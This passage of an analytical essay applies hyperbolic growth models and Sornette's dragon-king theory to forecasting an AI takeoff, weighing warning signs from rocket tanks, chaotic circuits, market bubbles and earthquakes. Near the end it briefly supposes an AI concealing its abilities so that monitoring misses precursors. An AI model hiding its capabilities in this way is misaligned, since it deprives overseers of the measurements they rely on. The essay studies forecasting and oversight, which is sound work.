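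Johansen and Sornette expected friction and the finite size of the Earth to smooth out the change of regime. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. On this view, the change began when population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date. That gap is 4% of the 2,000 years they studied.

This interpretation is reasonable physics, but it makes the forecast difficult to test. Continued acceleration would have supported the forecast, and Johansen and Sornette count the slowdown as support too. Their simplest curve gives average population growth of about 2.3% a year between 1987 and 1999, but the actual figure was 1.5%. If the regime change began in 1970, the most useful evidence for it was the falling growth rate, which anyone could see without calculating a blow-up date.

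They also said they were unsure what the new regime would be, and the same fitted curve is compatible with all the futures they considered. One was a severe recession caused by damage to the planet, perhaps with wealthy communities living behind fortifications. Others were a gradual move to an economy in balance with nature, or a society that valued knowledge over material wealth. They also considered that people might colonise other planets, which could start a new acceleration and lead to another singularity centuries later.

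### What the curve leaves out for AI

A hyperbolic fit to AI capability would show that the current growth law has to fail by a certain date, but not whether a shortage of chips, government intervention or a loss of human control will end it.

Forecasters can learn more by separating the growth rate into its parts, as with births and deaths. Some of the recent acceleration in AI probably comes from AI taking over research from people, and its share of the work cannot exceed 100%. Once AI does all the research, this shift could no longer raise β, but growth could still accelerate if β was positive by then. Limits on computing power or on how short research cycles can get are more like the limit on falling death rates, because they could end the acceleration itself.

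A new feedback could also arrive before the old trend runs out. Johansen and Sornette give a model in which technology and capital can blow up together even though technology alone would not. Let technology A and capital K follow

dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^c

and let some of the output that they produce go into more capital. With a fixed workforce, the pair reaches a singularity if θ + c > 1. Suppose θ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. While capital is fixed, technology eventually grows only with the square of time, which is slower than an exponential. Once output starts paying for more capital, the sum of the exponents is 1.1 and growth becomes hyperbolic. A forecaster who had only the earlier technology data would have found no blow-up date at all. AI companies that spend their revenue on more chips for AI research could close a similar loop.

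Uncertainty about β matters even more for AI than for world output, because AI is growing much faster. If METR's time horizon followed a hyperbola from its recent pace of one doubling every 129 days, the blow-up would be about five years away at β = 0.1 and six months away at β = 1. These dates illustrate the uncertainty and are not forecasts.

Someone who thinks takeoff is a trend can reply that even a rough date is better than being surprised. If a government needs several years to prepare, it should start now whether the blow-up is six months or five years away. AI forecasters also have more doublings than von Foerster had. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled about ten times between 2019 and 2025, whereas world population had doubled fewer than four times in the two millennia before 1960. The 1960 forecast was also right on an important point, that population growth had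 to stop accelerating before 2026. An exponential gives no such deadline, since growth of 2% a year from 1960 would have brought population to about 11 billion in 2026, which is large but possible.

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, is much less sympathetic. He compares forecasts of AI doom with the failed population forecasts of the 1970s, and thinks that charts and simulations make such predictions look more objective than they are. A precise blow-up date can have that effect, as 13 November 2026 did. But most of the 1970s forecasts he discusses were of famine or environmental collapse, which a growth curve alone cannot establish. The reply about rough dates depends only on the weaker claim that the present growth law cannot continue.

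That claim gives the latest possible date for a change, which may be far from the most likely one. Population growth peaked within about ten years of the publication of von Foerster's forecast, more than half a century before the doomsday it predicted. For AI, a rising β could instead bring the blow-up much sooner than first calculated. Forecasters can make better use of the curve by recalculating the date as new growth figures arrive. If the date keeps moving earlier, the feedback is probably getting stronger. If it moves later by more than a year each year, growth has already begun to slow.

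## If it is a dragon king, would there be warning signs?

By recalculating the blow-up date, a forecaster can tell whether growth is still accelerating, but can't detect a change in the growth law before it begins. Sornette thinks people can get advance warning of dragon kings, because an unusual mechanism produces them and anyone who understands it can look for signs that it is building up. Researchers have tried this on rocket tanks, electronic circuits and financial markets, with widely varying success.

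### What to look for

Sornette and Ouillon list changes that can precede a sudden shift between regimes. The system recovers more slowly from disturbances, its fluctuations get larger, and its parts move together more. It may flicker between two states. Measurements that reflect positive feedback may also accelerate towards a singularity.

Slower recovery and larger fluctuations have the same cause. Suppose that random shocks keep pushing some quantity away from its normal level, and that it keeps a fraction a of its deviation from one day to the next. The variance of the deviations is then

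variance = (variance of the shocks)/(1 − a²)

and a is also the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's. With shocks of variance 1, the results are:

| a | Days to recover halfway | Variance of the deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The shocks are the same size in every row. The fluctuations grow because the pull back to normal weakens, and at a = 1 it disappears.

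Sornette says such signs show that a shift is approaching, but not exactly when it will come. Sornette and Ouillon's list also counts either a rise or a fall in correlation over time as a sign. Sornette reports that volatility was often stable or falling before the great crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, while growth accelerated and different assets increasingly moved together. An investor who waited for volatility to rise could have missed the danger. Because almost any change would otherwise look like a warning, forecasters have to specify in advance which change they expect in a particular system.

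Some dragon kings may give no warning. Sornette and Ouillon explain that if only the size of the system controls the largest events, and they don't grow out of smaller ones, they may come at random times. Their example is the theory of characteristic earthquakes. If the timing is random, an event that happens once in 50 years on average has a 2% chance of happening each year, however long ago the last one was. Forecasters can estimate how often such events occur but not when the next will come, and the same is true of the largest events in a power law.

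They are more hopeful about finding warning signs for events that build up through amplification at smaller scales. Even small events that don't help cause the large one can sometimes signal that it is coming, because the same growing stress affects them. So calling a takeoff a dragon king does not settle whether it would give warning, which depends on its mechanism.

### Rocket tanks and chaotic circuits

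The most practical success comes from rocket pressure tanks made of layered carbon composite. Engineers raise the stress on a tank at a steady rate and record the sound energy from cracks inside it. Damage speeds up further damage, so the bursts of sound become more intense. Engineers estimate how much stress the tank can take by fitting the bursts to a curve that has a singularity at the point of rupture. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry routinely uses this method to check the reliability of composite structures.

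Sornette gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how accurate the predictions are. But the conditions for prediction are about as favourable as they could be, because engineers can test many nearly identical tanks, they control the stress, and they know what kind of event they are trying to predict.

In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, Cavalcante, Oriá, Sornette and colleagues (2013) went further and prevented dragon kings after predicting them. They connected two nearly identical electronic circuits whose voltages vary chaotically. One circuit drove the other, and the second usually followed the first closely. Occasionally, noise and small differences between the circuits briefly threw them out of step. The sizes of most of these events followed a power law with μ close to 1, but very large events were clearly more common than the power law would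 imply.

The largest events began when the state of the driving circuit stayed close to zero for an unusually long time. Near zero, tiny differences between the circuits grow quickly. The researchers therefore raised an alarm whenever a measure of the driving circuit's state, which can reach about 4, fell below 0.5. They chose this threshold by trial to minimize false predictions. During each alarm, they applied a correction of about 3% of the system's full range to the second circuit. The corrections were active only 1.5% of the time but eliminated the largest events without affecting the small and medium ones.

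This experiment is strong evidence that people can predict some dragon kings, and even prevent them with little effort. However, the warning was a quiet spell in one circuit, which isn't on the general list of precursors. The researchers knew to look for it because they understood the circuits. Cavalcante and colleagues think no single method is likely to work for every system. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) uses a form of machine learning to predict and suppress extreme events in a model of the same kind of circuits. Researchers can run both systems as often as they like.

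### Forecasting the end of bubbles

Markets are much harder, because nobody can rerun them. Sornette's method for bubbles, the log-periodic power law, fits this curve to the logarithm of the price p:

ln p = A + B·(t_c − t)^m + C·(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − ψ)

B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. The first two terms describe a price that climbs ever more steeply but, unlike a hyperbola, stays finite at t_c. The last term adds waves that get shorter as t_c approaches. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) attributes the waves to a contest between investors who follow the crowd and those who think the price is too high.

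The waves help date the end of the bubble. If two successive gaps between peaks last 8 weeks and 4 weeks, the next gaps should last 2 weeks, 1 week and so on. The remaining gaps add up to 4 weeks, so t_c is 4 weeks after the latest peak. Real prices are much noisier, and the curve has seven adjustable numbers, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself.

Yan and colleagues present two forecasts as successes:

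| Forecast | Window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, using data to 23 May 2008 | 17 May to 14 July (80%) | Inside: peak on 3 July |
| Shanghai, published 10 July 2009 | 17 to 27 July (60%) | Missed: peak on 4 August |
| Shanghai, published 10 July 2009 | 10 July to 10 August (80%) | Inside |
| Shanghai, recalculated five days later, unpublished | 19 July to 3 August (80%) | Missed by a day |

The group had diagnosed an oil bubble in June 2008, before the peak. But it calculated the window in the table after the crash, from data available beforehand. It also used only fits that put the end of the bubble less than six months after the last data point, which excluded any that would have contradicted an imminent end.

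The Shanghai forecast is better evidence, because the group published it in advance. On 29 July the market had its steepest fall since November 2008. It recovered to a peak on 4 August and then dropped sharply, losing 22% over the month. If 29 July counts as the end of the bubble, the recalculated window was right, but the original 60% window was too early. The method correctly identified a market in danger and came within weeks of the date.

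Sornette's other forecasts show a similar pattern. In October 2007 he told a hedge-fund conference that a bubble in an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong would end in early 2008. The investors replied that the Chinese government would prevent any turmoil before the Beijing Olympics in August 2008. The index fell by 20% about a month after the talk and by more than 65% over the following six months. Sornette counts this forecast as a success. He was right about the danger, but the fall began earlier than he predicted.

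A list of successes doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. Suppose crashes occur in 1 quarter out of 40, and a method flags 90% of the quarters with a crash and 5% of the others. Over 400 quarters, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, but publishing only the correct ones would make it look very accurate.

Yan and colleagues describe a good way to measure how well warning signs work. They plot the share of events that a method misses against the share of time it spends on alert. A method that is on alert 20% of the time should catch 20% of the events by luck, so a useful method must catch more. They applied this test to rebounds in the S&P 500, which are sharp recoveries after long falls. They chose their warning signs using data from before 1975, and the signs did better than chance on later data. This is real evidence that the signs have some power to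 predict rebounds. For the ends of bubbles, they offer two case studies and no count of false alarms.

Sornette's method predicts only when a bubble will end, and some bubbles level off instead of crashing, so there may be no crash even if the predicted date is exactly right. Preliminary work that Yan and colleagues cite suggests that about a third of bubbles end smoothly.

### When the theory of the mechanism is wrong

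Planners in Japan would have been better prepared for the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck near Tohoku in March 2011 if they had relied on ordinary statistics instead of believing in a special mechanism for large earthquakes. Hazard estimates based on the theory that large earthquakes on a fault have a characteristic size had all but ruled out an earthquake of that magnitude there.

A forecaster using the power law would have done better. They still could not have predicted the date of the earthquake, but they would not have ruled it out. Sornette puts μ for the energy of earthquakes at about 2/3. One step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, and 32^(2/3) is about 10. For every ten earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, the forecaster should therefore expect about one of magnitude 9 or more, unless there is good evidence that the fault cannot produce one.

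The evidence for a typical size was already disputed. Sornette explained in 2009 that researchers who studied a narrow strip around a single fault found an excess of large earthquakes. Critics replied that the excess disappeared when a whole region was studied, so it might result from how researchers drew the boundary of the study area. A theory of dragon kings can therefore make people falsely confident that the next giant event will resemble earlier ones and that it will come on schedule.

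People may also ignore warnings that are correct. Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 disasters, including the Fukushima nuclear accident that followed the Tohoku earthquake, and found that organisations had often suppressed signs of danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, engineers had data showing that cold weather increased damage to its rubber seals, but managers still launched it at 2 °C. These cases show that a precursor is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, but because Sornette and Chernov selected disasters, they don't show how often similar signs appear and nothing happens.

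### What carries over to AI?

Engineers can observe many identical tanks rupture, but forecasters of an AI takeoff can observe only smaller events before it happens. Each new model gives them another measurement of capability, and each research task that AI takes over is a small step towards automation. By definition, the amplifier behind a dragon king is not fully active in the smaller events, so measuring them precisely may reveal little about the large one. Forecasters would therefore have to rely on their theory of the mechanism.

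The most general precursor, slower recovery, does have an equivalent in AI research, because a one-off boost from a new tool fades as ideas get harder to find. If AI does a fixed share s of the work, and the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, the research equation implies that a small boost fades at the rate

λ·(1 − s)·n

where n is the growth rate of the human workforce. Boosts therefore last longer as AI takes over.

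This sign would be very hard to see. With λ = 0.6 and a workforce growing by 50% a year, 78% of the boost remains after one year if people do all the research. If AI does half the work, 89% remains, and if it does four-fifths, 95% remains. METR could say only that Anthropic's recent speed-up was probably between 1.3 and 3 times, so measurement error would hide differences this small. Forecasters would learn more from directly measuring AI's share of research and how much a better model speeds up the next improvement.

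Accelerating progress is a more promising sign, but it may not leave much time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model a takeoff as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times but increasingly often. In their examples, the acceleration exponent (ε) is 0.39, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months. They calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish this process from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

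| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Average time then left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The dates illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The more important result, from comparing the rows, is that progress in many small steps gives a much earlier warning than progress in a few large ones. This supports Christiano's view that a continuous takeoff would leave people more time to react. The calculation also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the observer knows the starting pace and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it arrives, while real observers see model releases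 and incomplete reports.

The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the blow-up gets closer. If each improvement doubles capability, the standard deviation of the time left is always 37% of the average time left, even when the observer knows every parameter. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up. It has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example the doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting immediately would give the government less than a 95% chance.

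The waves that Sornette uses to date the ends of bubbles would probably not help either. Li, Gao and colleagues find that their model produces similar waves in the rate at which improvements arrive. If each improvement doubles capability, the waves change the average rate by only a few parts in a quadrillion. They reach 11% only if each improvement multiplies the rate of progress tenfold. Waves in AI progress could have other causes, as they do in markets, but nobody has a theory of what those causes would be.

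Prevention also looks harder than in the circuits, where brief corrections of 3% were enough. In the model of Li, Gao and colleagues, diverting a constant share of AI labour away from capability research only delays the blow-up. To turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, the diverted share has to rise with capability, reaching 47% when capability is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times. A developer that expected its rivals to keep accelerating would have a strong reason not to divert that much.

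All these methods also work only if somebody can observe the process. Yudkowsky expects little visible change before a takeoff, and an AI that concealed its abilities would hide the most useful measurements. Secrecy among developers could hide them too. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the causes of its acceleration, so outsiders could miss a precursor that people inside the company had already seen.

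### Would foreseeing a takeoff mean foreseeing a catastrophe?

Sornette's own writing on AI describes a change of regime whose outcome is open. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that people have always had conflicting goals, but slow decisions and limited power have kept the damage within bounds. They see the main danger of AGI as the removal of those limits faster than institutions could adapt, rather than a hostile machine. They compare this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another within milliseconds and prices briefly collapsed.

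The paper describes AGI as an amplifier that arises within human society, even though a company or government may experience it as a shock from outside. This resembles the mechanism of a dragon king, but the paper does not apply the term to AGI. It predicts a major transition around 2050, give or take 20 years, which "does not correspond to a single event or technological breakthrough".

That date rests partly on Johansen and Sornette's 2001 analysis and was not forecast from AI data. The margin of error has since doubled from 10 years to 20. A window from 2030 to 2070 fits almost any view of when a takeoff might happen, so it gives little support to any of them.

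Sornette and colleagues also call for early-warning indicators, similar to slower recovery, that could detect growing concentrations of power, loss of resilience or runaway feedback. They don't specify what to measure. Their other recommendations include requiring delays and several stages of approval for AI decisions with irreversible consequences, and limiting how fast developers can deploy AI where safety is critical. These measures would be useful even if nothing indicated when a takeoff would happen.

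In Peter Hinssen's interview *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, Sornette says he expects three dragon kings in AI. The first is a crash in AI investment, which he considers certain and close, though he won't give a date. The second is the economic payoff one or two decades later, when people find uses for what investors overbuilt. The third is a change in humanity's place in the world once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, which he regards as an acceleration rather than a catastrophe.

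Only the crash resembles anything Sornette has tested with his methods, and because he gives no date, it would take a very long time to show that his prediction was wrong. There is no obvious population of smaller events to compare with the payoff or humanity's new role. An investor who correctly foresaw a crash in AI shares might also learn almost nothing from it about whether AI capability would keep accelerating afterwards. During the dot-com boom, according to Sornette, telecoms companies laid so much fibre-optic cable that customers needed only 5% of it at peak times, yet the surplus later became the backbone of companies like Google and Amazon.
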